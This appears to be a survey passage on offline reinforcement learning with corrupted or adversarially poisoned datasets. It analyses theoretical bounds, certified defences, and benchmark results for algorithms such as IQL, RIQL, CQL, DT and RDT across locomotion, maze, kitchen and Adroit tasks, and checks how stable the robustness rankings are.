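In the proof, the adversary concentrates its corruption on one rarely sampled state-action pair. Suppose a problem has 100 state-action pairs (d = 100). At least one pair must account for 1% of the data or less. An adversary that can corrupt only 0.5% of the data can therefore corrupt at least half of that pair's records and shift its average reward by 0.5. The learner can't tell whether the pair is really that good.

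At the benchmark's corruption rate of 0.3, an adversary can replace all the data for the rarest state-action pair when there are at least four pairs, because that pair has at most 25% of the data. Yang and colleagues' random draw would leave about 70% of that pair's records intact.

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm with guarantees close to the lower bound. If the data cover every direction in the feature space to a degree ξ and reward noise is small, the loss due to corruption is at most of order H³ε/ξ. More data doesn't reduce this upper bound. At the largest possible ξ, which is 1/d, it is of order H³dε, which matches the lower bound except for the powers of H.

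In this setting, an episode of H = 1,000 steps can earn at most 1,000 points, while H³ is a billion. Leaving out constants, the guarantee is therefore meaningful only if d·ε is below one in a million. The bounds describe how the loss grows with the corruption rate and the number of features, but they can't predict a score on Hopper.

When the data cover only some behavior, the corruption term in Zhang and colleagues' guarantee grows with the square root of the corruption rate ε instead of with ε itself, and the learner has to know ε in advance. They prove that this requirement is unavoidable, using an example with two actions.

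Suppose 10% of a large dataset records action 1, with an average reward of 0.75, and the rest records action 2, with an average of 0.5. If the data are clean, action 1 is better. But an adversary who can corrupt 5% of the records could have produced the same dataset when action 1 is worth only 0.25, by changing the reward from 0 to 1 in half of action 1's records. A learner that chooses correctly when the data are clean must choose action 1, so it chooses wrongly when they are corrupted. An online agent could tell the two cases apart by trying action 1 a few more times.

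Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, study the case where the number of features, d, exceeds the amount of data, which makes bounds that grow with d useless. They assume that only s of the features matter and that the adversary may rewrite a fraction ε of whole trajectories. Where the data cover only one good policy, their corruption bound is of order H³√(sκε), where κ measures how poorly the data cover that policy. Under the same assumptions, the bound for Zhang and colleagues' method is of order H³√(dκε). With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the new bound is about 32 times smaller.

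When the data cover everything, neither bound is always better. Tran and colleagues' bound contains s√ε where the earlier one contains √d·ε. With s = 10 and a corruption rate ε of 1%, the two terms are equal at d = 10,000 features, and the earlier bound is better with fewer features.

Rates of corrupted trajectories and corrupted transitions aren't interchangeable. Altering one transition in every 1,000-step episode corrupts 0.1% of the transitions but 100% of the trajectories.

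### Does IQL's guarantee cover the benchmark?

The previous section introduced the limit that Yang and colleagues prove on the return IQL loses to corruption. Leaving out imitation errors, it is

(2·R_max / (1 − γ)²) · √(M·ζ/N)

R_max is the largest reward, M is a coverage measure of at least 1, and ζ is the cumulative corruption level. Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL is robust because this term goes to zero when ζ grows more slowly than N, an assumption they call mild.

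The benchmark doesn't satisfy the assumption because its corruption rate is fixed at 0.3, so the number of corrupted records grows in proportion to N. If each corrupted record adds z to ζ on average, then ζ = 0.3·N·z, and √(ζ/N) = √(0.3z) for a dataset of any size. For the term to vanish, the rate would have to fall as the dataset grows. If a dataset 100 times the size of Hopper medium-replay had only 120,600 corrupted transitions, the rate would be 0.3% and the term would be a tenth as large.

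Yang and colleagues recognise this in an appendix remark. When they apply their theorem to Zhang and colleagues' setting, the corruption error is of order √ε, which is constant for a fixed corruption rate. They add that their theorem can handle a dataset where every record is slightly wrong, which Zhang and colleagues' result may not. This is an advantage, but the error still doesn't vanish unless the average corruption per record shrinks.

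The bound can also exceed the highest possible return. Suppose R_max = 3, γ = 0.99, every reward equals 3, and 30% of the rewards are flipped. Each flip adds 12 to ζ, so ζ/N is 3.6 and the bound is at least 60,000 × √3.6, or about 114,000 points. The highest possible discounted return is 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. For the bound to fall below 300, the flip rate would have to be about two in a million, which is less than one reward in the Hopper medium-replay dataset.

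The proof also assumes that IQL has already learned the optimal value function, and considers only how corruption affects the policy IQL then extracts. This removes much of the difficulty IQL faces in practice, because corrupted next states harm it through the critic's targets. Yang and colleagues justify the assumption by showing that a loss function like RIQL's can recover correct values despite heavy-tailed errors, provided the errors average zero. Flipped rewards and next states chosen for their low value produce errors that don't average zero.

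The quantities in the theorem plausibly matter, and imitation weighted by a critic holds up better in the experiments than most alternatives. But the evidence that IQL is robust at a corruption rate of 0.3 is experimental, and the theorem adds little to it.

### Certified guarantees

An attack gives only an upper bound on the worst-case score. If an algorithm scores 55 after an attack, its worst-case score within that attack's budget is 55 or lower. A certificate guarantees a minimum score or a behavior that holds under every attack within the budget.

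COPA (Wu and colleagues, 2022) was an early framework of this kind for offline reinforcement learning. According to Yang and colleagues, it determines how many poisoned trajectories a policy can tolerate under several criteria. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers up to r changes to either trajectories or single transitions. These changes can be additions, deletions or alterations, so the adversary has options that the benchmarks never use.

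The 2025 defence builds on differential privacy, which limits the effect of any single record by adding randomness to training. In the simplest version, changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most eᵖ, where p is a privacy setting, and changing r records changes it by a factor of at most eʳᵖ. If returns can't be negative, the expected return after r changes is therefore at least e⁻ʳᵖ times the expected return with clean data. With p = 0.01, the guaranteed share is about 37% after 100 changed records and about 0.005% after 1,000.

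The benchmark changes about 120,600 transitions in Hopper medium-replay. At that scale, this simple kind of guarantee would need a p of around 0.00001 to be useful, and with that much randomness the policy would probably learn almost nothing. Certificates are more promising when few transitions are changed. They also apply only to algorithms trained in a special way, so they can't show how an ordinary IQL or RIQL agent would perform.

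### Why use the benchmark anyway?

The fixed attack takes far less compute than an adaptive one would. Testing seven algorithms on twelve combinations of robot and component, with four seeds each, takes 336 training runs for each kind of corruption. An adaptive attack that retrained the learner just 100 times for each algorithm and combination would add 8,400 runs, and 100 updates may be far too few to find a strong attack.

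A non-adaptive attack is repeatable and gives every algorithm the same data. Under an adaptive attack, a high score might mean only that the attacker's optimisation had failed. *RORL* found something similar in its tests on trained agents, where attacks guided by EDAC's own critic worked poorly against EDAC.

These are good reasons to use the benchmark to compare algorithms under a fixed disturbance. But a high score doesn't show that an algorithm is robust to adversaries, because an adversary who knows the algorithm may lower its performance much further.

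Researchers could make the shared attack stronger while still training every algorithm on the same data. Yang and colleagues' attack critic could calculate a TD error for every clean transition in one pass through the dataset, and the attack could then alter the 30% with the largest errors instead of a random 30%. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that this would matter a great deal for CQL. Running both versions would show how much of an algorithm's score depends on the attacker choosing transitions at random.

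## Do results on the D4RL locomotion tasks hold in other domains?

Most of the scores so far come from three simulated robots that run forward, and only some of the findings hold on other tasks. RIQL still beats IQL in a maze, and adversarial corruption is still most harmful when it targets the actions if the robot is an arm or a hand. But algorithms that rely on a critic fall behind when the dataset shrinks to a few tens of thousands of transitions, and the component whose corruption hurts IQL most changes with the data.

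### How the tasks differ

D4RL contains several families of tasks besides locomotion. Corruption studies have used several of them, including the three compared with locomotion in the table.

| Tasks | What the agent does | Origin of the data | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, medium-replay | Runs forward | An agent's experience during training | 202,000 to 402,000 |
| AntMaze | Walks a four-legged robot to a goal in a maze | A trained walking controller sent to various points | About 1,000,000 |
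| Kitchen | Uses a robot arm for four chores, such as opening a microwave | People steering the arm | 3,680 or 136,950 |
| Adroit, expert | Uses a robot hand to open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball | A trained expert policy | 10,000 after sampling 1% |

The locomotion tasks give a reward at every step. AntMaze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that, so its normalised score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. Kitchen gives one point per chore, which adds 25 points to the normalised score.

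Sparse rewards make learning the critic harder, because the value of an early step comes entirely from a reward that may be hundreds of steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 300 steps away adds only 0.05 to that value, and the critic has to rank actions by even smaller differences.

### AntMaze

Yang and colleagues tested random but not adversarial corruption on four AntMaze datasets, two from a medium maze and two from a large one. They lowered the corruption rate from 0.3 to 0.2 and the corruption scale for states and next states from 1 to 0.3. Each score below is an average over the four datasets.

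| Algorithm | Observation | Action | Reward | Dynamics | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIQL | 20.7 | 47.8 | 33.0 | 36.6 | 34.5 |
| IQL | 4.8 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| CQL | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 5.2 |
| BC, DT and EDAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

RIQL, IQL and CQL finish in the same order as on the locomotion tasks. RIQL's advantage over IQL comes from the datasets with corrupted states, rewards and next states, and the two are level when only actions are corrupted. Decision Transformer (DT) scores just above IQL on locomotion but scores zero here.

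Those zeros probably have little to do with corruption. Behaviour cloning (BC) ignores rewards and next states, so its scores in those two columns are in effect its clean scores, and they are zero on all four datasets. BC fails at these mazes because D4RL's designers meant AntMaze to test whether an algorithm can join parts of different episodes into one route. DT also imitates recorded sequences, so its zeros may have the same cause. The table includes no clean runs for DT or EDAC that would settle the question.

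IQL scores 49.0 with corrupted actions, which suggests that it can reach the goal in about half its attempts when the rest of the data is sound. Its scores of 4.8 with corrupted states and 5.6 with corrupted rewards therefore represent large losses.

The gentler settings limit what anyone can compare. A lower score on AntMaze than on Hopper doesn't measure how much more fragile the algorithms are, because the two tests used different amounts of noise. Comparing columns within AntMaze is no safer, since actions moved by up to one standard deviation and states by up to 0.3. What remains is the comparison between algorithms trained on the same corrupted data, which favours RIQL over IQL in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and component. (Yang and colleagues chose RIQL's settings separately for each of the 16.)

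The protocol lowered the corruption rate from 0.3 to 0.2 but still redrew rewards from the range ±30. That limit is 30 times the only positive reward in this task, compared with about nine times a good reward on Hopper. Corrupting 20% of the rewards on copies of the goal-reaching transition gives them a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 7.8. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is less than half that of a Hopper reward of 3 corrupted at a rate of 0.3. This would help explain why IQL averaged 5.6 here, after averaging 59.1 on locomotion with randomly corrupted rewards.

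In a maze, state noise can move the ant's recorded position a long way, because the state includes two position coordinates whose standard deviations are measured across the whole maze. If one of those standard deviations were 6 metres (an invented figure), a change of 0.3 standard deviations could move the recorded position by 1.8 metres, perhaps to the far side of a wall. On Hopper, the same change would move the torso's height by a few centimetres.

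### Kitchen, Adroit and small datasets

Xu and colleagues ran their tests on scarce data. They used 10% of the episodes in the locomotion datasets, 1% of those in Adroit, and all of Kitchen, which was already small. They kept the corruption rate at 0.3 and the scale at 1 for states, actions and rewards.

They also introduced Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), which adds three defences to DT. During training, it randomly drops some of the internal features it computes from each input, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one. It also gives less weight to records it predicts badly, assuming that corrupted actions and rewards are harder to predict than true ones. The weight is exp(−β·δ²), where δ is the prediction error. An error of 0.3 cuts a record's weight to about 0.07 with the Kitchen setting of β = 30, but only to 0.91 with the locomotion setting of β = 1. Finally, from halfway through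 training, RDT replaces actions or rewards whose prediction errors are extreme outliers with its own predictions. In a test of this step on corrupted actions, 80% to 90% of the flagged records were actually corrupted by the time the corrections began.

The table gives average scores by domain, under random corruption first and then adversarial corruption.

| Algorithm | Locomotion (10%) | Kitchen | Adroit (1%) | All 27 settings |
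|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 9.1 → 8.3 | 25.3 → 22.0 | 58.9 → 46.1 | 31.1 → 25.5 |
| CQL | 7.9 → 7.7 | 3.6 → 1.4 | −0.1 → −0.1 | 3.8 → 3.0 |
| RIQL | 13.7 → 12.1 | 35.4 → 31.4 | 38.9 → 46.8 | 29.3 → 30.1 |
| DT | 21.2 → 20.2 | 33.6 → 30.4 | 80.6 → 74.6 | 45.1 → 41.7 |
| RDT | 28.0 → 25.7 | 47.3 → 46.4 | 98.2 → 90.7 | 57.8 → 54.3 |

RDT has the highest average in every domain. RIQL beat every other algorithm by a wide margin in the locomotion tests in its original paper, but it scores slightly below BC across all random settings combined. Most of this deficit comes from Adroit, where RIQL trails BC by 20 points under random corruption. In Kitchen, it beats BC by 10 points and roughly matches DT.

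These reversals don't show up in the overall averages because Adroit's scores are much larger than the others. A 10-point gain on Adroit counts as much as doubling BC's score on the reduced locomotion data.

Whether the state, the action or the reward is corrupted, CQL scores about zero on Adroit, and UWMSG, which also has a critic, scores about zero on both Adroit and Kitchen. These scores can't show which kind of corruption does more harm. The algorithms could also be learning nothing from so few records even when the data is clean, which the published tables can't rule out because they list only corrupted scores for these tasks.

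RIQL's network architecture may partly explain its poor performance. When Xu and colleagues gave RIQL's policy the same transformer architecture as DT, RIQL improved considerably, most of all on Adroit, but still didn't beat RDT. The same change didn't help UWMSG.

### Adversarial corruption outside locomotion

On the locomotion tasks, adversarial corruption of actions did more harm than random noise, but adversarial corruption of states often did less harm. The same pattern appears in Kitchen and Adroit, even though Xu and colleagues computed their attack with a different critic and stored the data as whole episodes.

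| Algorithm | Kitchen, states | Kitchen, actions | Adroit, states | Adroit, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 16.8 → 23.4 | 22.8 → 6.3 | 57.8 → 60.2 | 49.1 → 8.3 |
| RIQL | 28.3 → 40.4 | 31.5 → 8.0 | 38.1 → 44.5 | 39.6 → 42.4 |
| DT | 33.3 → 37.9 | 23.1 → 5.4 | 84.7 → 85.3 | 73.2 → 47.5 |
| RDT | 43.8 → 49.1 | 43.1 → 34.1 | 93.9 → 95.4 | 96.5 → 80.3 |

The adversarial version does better in all eight comparisons on states, although several of the gains are too small to mean much. It does worse in seven of the eight comparisons on actions, and the exception, RIQL on Adroit, has very large margins of error (±29.4 on one of its scores).

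The Kitchen results weaken the explanation that adversarial states are mild because of their effect on an algorithm's value estimates. The locomotion results suggested this explanation because BC, which has no critic, barely gained from these states. In Kitchen, however, BC gained 6.6 points, and DT, which also has no critic, gained 4.6. The results would still fit the other explanation, that the search produces states the robot seldom visits during the test.

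Xu and colleagues also found that DT depends on different inputs in different domains. In Kitchen, it did better with longer histories and needed the return-to-go little, while the return-to-go mattered more in locomotion. They attribute this to Kitchen's sparse rewards, which make the return-to-go less informative. A protocol that corrupts rewards would then test an input that DT relies on in locomotion but uses little in Kitchen.

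### Is it the domain or the size of the dataset?

Kitchen and Adroit use different robots from the original locomotion tests and much smaller datasets, so a difference in results could come from either change. Xu and colleagues' locomotion results allow a cleaner test of dataset size, since they ran the same three robots with the full data and with 10% of it. These results are averages under random corruption of states, actions and rewards.

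| Algorithm | Full data | 10% of episodes | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 26.6 | 9.1 | 34% |
| CQL | 31.0 | 7.9 | 26% |
| UWMSG | 35.6 | 10.6 | 30% |
| RIQL | 47.0 | 13.7 | 29% |
| DT | 48.9 | 21.2 | 43% |
| RDT | 53.3 | 28.0 | 53% |

With the full data, RIQL and DT are within two points of each other. With a tenth of the data and the same robot, reward and corruption settings, DT leads by more than 50%. So dataset size alone can produce much of the advantage that sequence models show in the small-data tests. In runs with 20% and 50% of the locomotion data, and with 5% and 10% of Adroit, RIQL was also comparable to DT on the larger datasets and fell behind on the smaller ones.

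RIQL's full-data figure is probably too low. Xu and colleagues trained it for 1,000 epochs, a third of the training in the original paper, and say it may need longer to converge on the full data. RIQL scored 72.7 with corrupted actions and 70.5 with corrupted rewards in the original paper, compared with 57.8 and 60.4 in Xu and colleagues' experiments. With longer training, RIQL might therefore lead on the full data instead of tying, which would make the effect of dataset size even larger.

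BC does not use rewards, so its scores under reward corruption are clean scores, as in AntMaze. In Xu and colleagues' tables, these scores are identical under random and adversarial rewards. They give a reference point in every domain for how much of the drop is unrelated to corruption.

| Dataset | BC, clean | BC, random states | BC, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, full | 28.7 | 26.2 | 25.0 |
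| Locomotion, 10% | 10.6 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Kitchen, 3,680 transitions | 36.0 | 15.9 | 3.5 |
| Kitchen, 136,950 transitions (average of two datasets) | 36.5 | 17.3 | 32.4 |
| Adroit, 1% | 69.7 | 57.8 | 49.1 |

On locomotion, removing 90% of the episodes lowered BC's score by 18 points, and corrupting 30% of the remaining states or actions lowered it by only about two more. Most of the loss behind its score of 8.6 on the reduced data therefore comes from having only 20 to 200 episodes to imitate, rather than from corruption.

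The two sizes of Kitchen dataset show the effect of dataset size within one domain. BC trained on clean data scores nearly the same on both. Corrupted actions reduce its score by about 90% on the small dataset and about 11% on the large one, which has 37 times as many transitions. BC learns to predict the recorded actions, so errors in them become errors in its training targets, and these average out only when there are enough similar records.

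Corrupting the states cut BC's score by about half on both datasets, so more data did not help. This is a known problem in regression. Noise in the inputs, unlike noise in the outputs, makes the fitted relationship flatter and more blurred than the real one, and more data with the same noise doesn't correct it. On locomotion, the same noise lowered BC's score by only about 9% with the full data and 19% with a tenth of it, so much of the loss in Kitchen seems to come from the domain. Kitchen's state has 60 numbers and Hopper's has 11. If all of them varied in the data, the typical distance between a true and a corrupted state would be √(60/3), or about 4.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 for Hopper. The real distance is probably smaller, because numbers that never change have a standard deviation of zero and receive no noise. The arm in Kitchen must also reach particular objects, and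 a blurred policy may miss a handle, while a slightly blurred running gait still moves forward.

Size doesn't account for every result either. CQL and UWMSG scored close to zero on the larger Kitchen datasets, which have more than four times as many transitions as the reduced Hopper data, so something else about the task makes them fail. RIQL, by contrast, did better than DT on the smallest dataset, which has 3,680 Kitchen transitions, averaging 36.8 against 31.2 under random corruption. That dataset consists of people completing the chores in order. RIQL learns its policy by weighted imitation, so when all the demonstrations are good, even a poor critic would do limited damage.

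### Better data

Yang and colleagues repeated their random corruption tests on the medium-expert datasets, in which half the records come from an expert. Every algorithm's reference score changes with the better data, and BC's changes most.

| Algorithm | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 23.7 | 69.3 |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 19.4 |
| MSG | 17.0 | 7.6 |
| CQL | 35.5 | 64.2 |
| SQL | 33.8 | 70.3 |
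| IQL | 43.6 | 81.5 |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 95.3 |

Corruption barely changed BC's score on either dataset. BC scored 69.3 on medium-expert, compared with a clean average of 70.1 from the runs in which only rewards or next states were corrupted, and 23.7 on medium-replay, compared with a clean 23.8. Its score under corruption was nearly 46 points higher on medium-expert because that dataset contains better behavior to copy.

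IQL beat BC by 84% on medium-replay and only 18% on medium-expert. CQL beat BC comfortably on medium-replay but trailed it on medium-expert. On a dataset of good demonstrations, a critic would therefore help much less than the medium-replay results suggest.

The component whose corruption harms IQL most also differs between the datasets. On medium-replay, corrupted next states did the most harm, leaving IQL with an average score of 18.6. On medium-expert, IQL averaged 83.5 with corrupted next states, and corrupted observations did the most harm, leaving it at 55.1. The contrast is sharpest on Hopper, where IQL with corrupted next states scored 1.3 on medium-replay and 69.7 ± 25.3 on medium-expert. The claim that offline algorithms are especially vulnerable to corrupted dynamics is well supported for medium-replay data but much less so for medium-expert data.

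The medium-expert datasets are also about five to ten times as large as the medium-replay ones, so the test changes both quality and size. Xu and colleagues held size roughly constant by sampling 2% of the "medium" and "expert" locomotion datasets, about 20,000 transitions each. RIQL averaged 35.1, DT 34.8 and RDT 42.0 on the medium data, compared with 27.6, 32.3 and 44.1 on the expert data. At this size, RIQL and DT did no better with expert data than with medium data. Their expert-data results were worst on HalfCheetah, where RIQL scored between −1.3 and 2.7 and DT between 2.9 and 4.9, although the expert that generated the data would score around 100.

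One plausible reason is that expert episodes cover a narrow range of postures. When a policy trained on 20 of them makes a small error, it enters a posture that isn't in the data and has no example to imitate. The medium-expert datasets are large enough that this matters less.

Which algorithm copes better depends on a dataset's mixture of good and bad episodes as well as its size. RIQL and DT tied on 2% of the medium data, but DT led clearly on 10% of the medium-replay data, which covers the same robots and has a similar number of transitions. DT may benefit from mixed data because it takes the desired return as an input, which lets it treat good and bad episodes differently.

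### Driving, electricity and trading

Three further tests use tasks that don't involve robots. In one, Yang, Wang and colleagues randomly corrupted all four components of the data for a lane-keeping task in the CARLA driving simulator, and they report that their algorithm TRACER did best. In D4RL's version of the task, the agent's observations are small camera images, which makes this a rare test of corrupted image data among these experiments, but it covers only one task and one kind of corruption.

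Uniform noise probably affects images differently from locomotion states. A Hopper state contains one number for the torso's height, and if noise changes it, the other numbers only partly indicate the true value. An image of a road contains many pixels from the same patch, so a network can average out independent errors in them. Real cameras tend to fail in ways that affect whole areas, such as glare, dirt on the lens or a lost frame, and averaging neighbouring pixels would not remove these errors.

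Xu and colleagues used two tasks from NeoRL, a benchmark meant to be closer to practical applications. In CityLearn, the agent controls energy storage to smooth electricity demand, and in Finance, it trades in a simulated market. They again sampled about 20,000 transitions and applied random corruption. Scores are raw rewards, averaged over corrupted states, actions and rewards.

| Algorithm | CityLearn | Finance |
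|---|---|---|
| DeFog | 38,755 | 373.0 |
| RIQL | 29,654 | 372.1 |
| DT | 37,032 | 361.8 |
| RDT | 39,034 | 433.5 |

DeFog is a version of DT that other researchers built to cope with dropped frames. RDT scores highest on both CityLearn and Finance, although it beats DeFog by only 0.7% on CityLearn. RIQL is 20% below DT on CityLearn and 3% above it on Finance. Without clean scores or the score of a random policy, we can't tell how much corruption hurt each method. For example, RIQL might score about 30,000 on CityLearn even if trained on clean data.

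### Errors that real equipment makes

The experiments in this section all begin with clean data from a simulator and add errors generated by a formula. Researchers therefore know exactly which records are wrong, and they can run the trained policy in the simulator to measure how much its performance drops. With hospital or factory records, nobody has a clean copy, and testing a policy trained on them could be dangerous, so researchers would have to estimate its performance from the same flawed records.

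The formulas could still imitate real faults more closely, most obviously by letting errors persist over time. The current protocols draw the error for each corrupted state independently, whereas a badly calibrated sensor is wrong by a similar amount at every step until someone repairs it.

That difference matters a good deal for sequence models. Suppose independent uniform noise with ε = 1 corrupts 30% of the readings in a 20-step history. The average error over the 20 readings has a standard deviation of about 0.07 times the dimension's standard deviation. If a single offset drawn from the same range is instead added to every reading in the episode, that figure is 0.58, about eight times as much. DT's use of history is a plausible reason for its resistance to corrupted states, and a constant offset would remove most of that benefit.

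A constant offset might harm a critic less than independent noise does. It shifts s and s′ by the same amount, so the recorded movement between them stays correct, while independent noise creates impossible jumps. DT's lead over critic-based methods with corrupted states could therefore shrink or reverse under constant offsets, which are more common in practice. This is an inference from how the algorithms work, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could corrupt 30% of the episodes instead of 30% of the states and draw one set of multipliers for each episode, which keeps the rate and scale unchanged.

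Sensor dropout is another common fault. The recording system may store a zero, leave a gap, or repeat the last reading. A gap is easy to detect, and an algorithm can learn to ignore it. DeFog is trained to handle gaps by hiding whole frames at random. This didn't help with the noise in Xu and colleagues' tests, where DeFog averaged 38.1 under random corruption and plain DT averaged 45.1. When they corrupted the states, hiding whole states worked less well than dropping internal features. They suggest that a corrupted episode has too little spare information left to lose more of it. Robustness to missing readings appears to be separate from robustness to wrong ones.

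Repeated readings are harder to spot because each one is a posture the robot really had. They also distort the critic's target, because a frozen sensor makes s′ equal to s and the target becomes r + γV(s). A critic fitted only to such records would give that state the value r/(1 − γ), as if the robot would stay there and collect the same reward forever. For a Hopper that is about to fall but still earns 1 point per step, that would be 100 with γ = 0.99, when the true value might be 5. The critic's estimates for such postures rise as the sensor freezes more often shortly before a fall.

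Uniform noise doesn't produce frozen readings, since it moves s′ away from s at random. The adversarial search doesn't either, because it looks for next states with low values, and a frozen reading before a fall gives a value that is too high. An algorithm could do well on both standard tests and still learn from frozen readings that falling is safe.

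## Do robustness rankings survive a change of protocol?

A robustness ranking helps someone choose an algorithm only if the order stays roughly the same when the corruption differs from the benchmark's. The published scores allow several checks of this, because Yang and colleagues ran the same algorithms with random and adversarial corruption, at two scales and on four components, and later papers retrained some of those algorithms.

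### Counting agreeing pairs

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how well two orderings of the same items agree. A pair of items agrees if the same item is ahead in both orderings, and otherwise it disagrees. Then

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average. Seven algorithms form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs.

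These are the overall averages of Yang and colleagues' seven algorithms at ε = 1, from best to worst:

- Random: RIQL 60.0, IQL 43.6, CQL 35.5, SQL 33.8, BC 23.7, EDAC 23.5, MSG 17.0
- Adversarial: RIQL 56.2, IQL 33.1, SQL 26.9, CQL 26.6, EDAC 21.7, BC 20.5, MSG 13.7

The count goes as follows:

- RIQL is ahead of the other six in both lists, which gives 6 agreeing pairs.
- IQL is ahead of the remaining five in both, which gives 5.
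- CQL and SQL are each ahead of BC, EDAC and MSG in both, which gives 6.
- BC and EDAC are each ahead of MSG in both, which gives 2.
- CQL and SQL change places, and so do BC and EDAC, which gives 2 disagreeing pairs.

Of the 21 pairs, 19 agree and 2 disagree, so τ is 17/21, or 0.81. The printed SQL average of 25.8 doesn't match SQL's twelve scores. Using it would keep CQL ahead of SQL and raise τ to 19/21, or 0.90.

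The correction matters little in practice, because τ ignores the size of the gaps. The two pairs that change places are never more than 2 points apart, while RIQL leads IQL by at least 16. τ is also coarse with only seven algorithms. Two unrelated rankings would reach a τ of 0.52 or more about 7% of the time, and 0.81 or more about 0.5%.

### Doubling the scale

The overall ranking looks stable at ε = 1. Yang and colleagues repeated both kinds of corruption at ε = 2, but only on Walker2d and Hopper. The table gives average scores over those two robots at both scales, with each algorithm's rank in brackets.

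| Algorithm | Random, ε = 1 | Adversarial, ε = 1 | Random, ε = 2 | Adversarial, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIQL | 70.5 (1) | 66.0 (1) | 71.6 (1) | 46.6 (1) |
| IQL | 47.6 (2) | 33.5 (3) | 46.6 (2) | 20.8 (3) |
| CQL | 41.9 (3) | 40.0 (2) | 22.2 (4) | 23.6 (2) |
| SQL | 35.1 (4) | 28.6 (4) | 25.9 (3) | 8.7 (6) |
| EDAC | 24.1 (5) | 23.4 (5) | 15.0 (6) | 8.0 (7) |
| BC | 17.9 (6) | 15.8 (6) | 16.8 (5) | 13.9 (4) |
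| MSG | 16.6 (7) | 10.0 (7) | 14.8 (7) | 10.7 (5) |

At ε = 2, five of the 21 algorithm pairs switch order between random and adversarial corruption, so Kendall's τ falls to 11/21, or 0.52. CQL passes IQL, and SQL drops from third to sixth.

The larger scale doesn't explain both changes, because CQL is already ahead of IQL under adversarial corruption at ε = 1 when HalfCheetah is left out. Including HalfCheetah puts IQL ahead, since CQL averages about zero on that robot under adversarial corruption and IQL averages 32.

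SQL's score does fall because of the larger corruption scale, and flipped rewards account for about 85% of the drop. With flipped rewards, SQL scored 78.1 on Walker2d and 57.9 on Hopper at ε = 1, but about zero on both at ε = 2, where flipped rewards carry almost no signal. RIQL still scored 81.1 on Walker2d under the same corruption, though only 35.5 on Hopper.

The ε = 2 scores also help clarify how the attack searches for actions, which its description leaves partly open. A search that started at the centre of its box and moved each entry by exactly 0.01 per step would produce the same actions at both scales. But all 14 combinations of algorithm and robot scored lower with adversarial actions at ε = 2, and RIQL's score on Walker2d fell from 66.1 to 7.9. The search must therefore have moved further, which suggests that it used random starting points or steps that depend on the size of the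 gradient.

Changing the rate can also reorder algorithms. *Drift Q-Learning* compared its own method, DriftQL, with ReBRAC, an algorithm that penalises actions far from the recorded ones. On a maze task, ReBRAC led when random actions replaced a smaller share of the recorded ones, but DriftQL led when they replaced 40%. Testing at a single rate would have missed this reversal. On a cube-moving task, DriftQL led at all three rates.

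Some rankings are more consistent. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports that its modified IQL beat ordinary IQL at every corruption rate and scale tested. These results cover only one robot, HalfCheetah, and only corrupted observations.

### One component at a time

The order of the methods changes much more than the overall averages show. Under random corruption of observations, the order from best to worst is RIQL, IQL, CQL, BC, SQL, MSG, EDAC. Under random corruption of actions, EDAC moves from last to first, followed by RIQL, SQL, IQL, CQL, MSG, BC. The two orders agree on eleven pairs and disagree on ten, so Kendall's τ is 1/21, or about 0.05.

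The same calculation for every pair of components gives these values of τ at ε = 1:

| Components compared | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and action | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Observation and reward | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Observation and dynamics | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Action and reward | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Action and dynamics | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Reward and dynamics | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The average is 0.36. Switching from random to adversarial corruption of the same component gives 0.62 for observations, 0.81 for actions, 0.43 for rewards and 0.71 for next states, an average of 0.64. So the ranking depends more on which component is corrupted than on whether the corruption is random or adversarial, even though papers usually present random versus adversarial as the main distinction.

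Under random corruption, the algorithms rank in a broadly similar order for every component except actions, and EDAC comes last in all three of those similar rankings. Under adversarial corruption, the action and reward rankings resemble each other instead, mainly because EDAC and SQL do well with flipped rewards while CQL drops in the ranking.

EDAC's first place under random action corruption depends on ε. On Walker2d and Hopper, it averaged 92.0 at ε = 1, ahead of RIQL's 87.6, but at ε = 2 it averaged 54.7 and came fourth, behind RIQL, IQL and SQL.

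### How the average is weighted

Yang and colleagues average the scores for the four components with equal weight. Whether this matters depends on which places in the ranking are at stake, and two additional baselines show how close some of them are. The paper reports Decision Transformer (DT) and UWMSG in separate tables, with these overall averages:

| Algorithm | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
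| RIQL | 60.0 | 56.2 |
| DT | 46.0 | 42.7 |
| IQL | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| UWMSG | 34.0 | 20.0 |
| MSG | 17.0 | 13.7 |

DT replaces IQL in second place under both kinds of corruption, but the paper's main tables omit DT. Across all nine algorithms, τ between the random and adversarial rankings is 26/36, or 0.72. Much of the disagreement comes from UWMSG, which falls from fifth place to eighth.

UWMSG was designed to withstand corrupted rewards and next states, but under random corruption it improved on MSG much more with corrupted actions than with corrupted next states. It raised MSG's average from 20.3 to 55.6 with corrupted rewards and from 38.3 to 65.7 with corrupted actions, but only from 7.2 to 9.6 with corrupted next states. Yang and colleagues suspect that UWMSG's explicit estimate of uncertainty is unstable.

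DT's second place depends on the weights. Under random corruption, it trails IQL by 42.6 points when actions are corrupted and leads by an average of 17.3 over the other three components. If w is the weight on actions and the other three share the rest equally, DT's lead is

17.3 × (1 − w) − 42.6 × w

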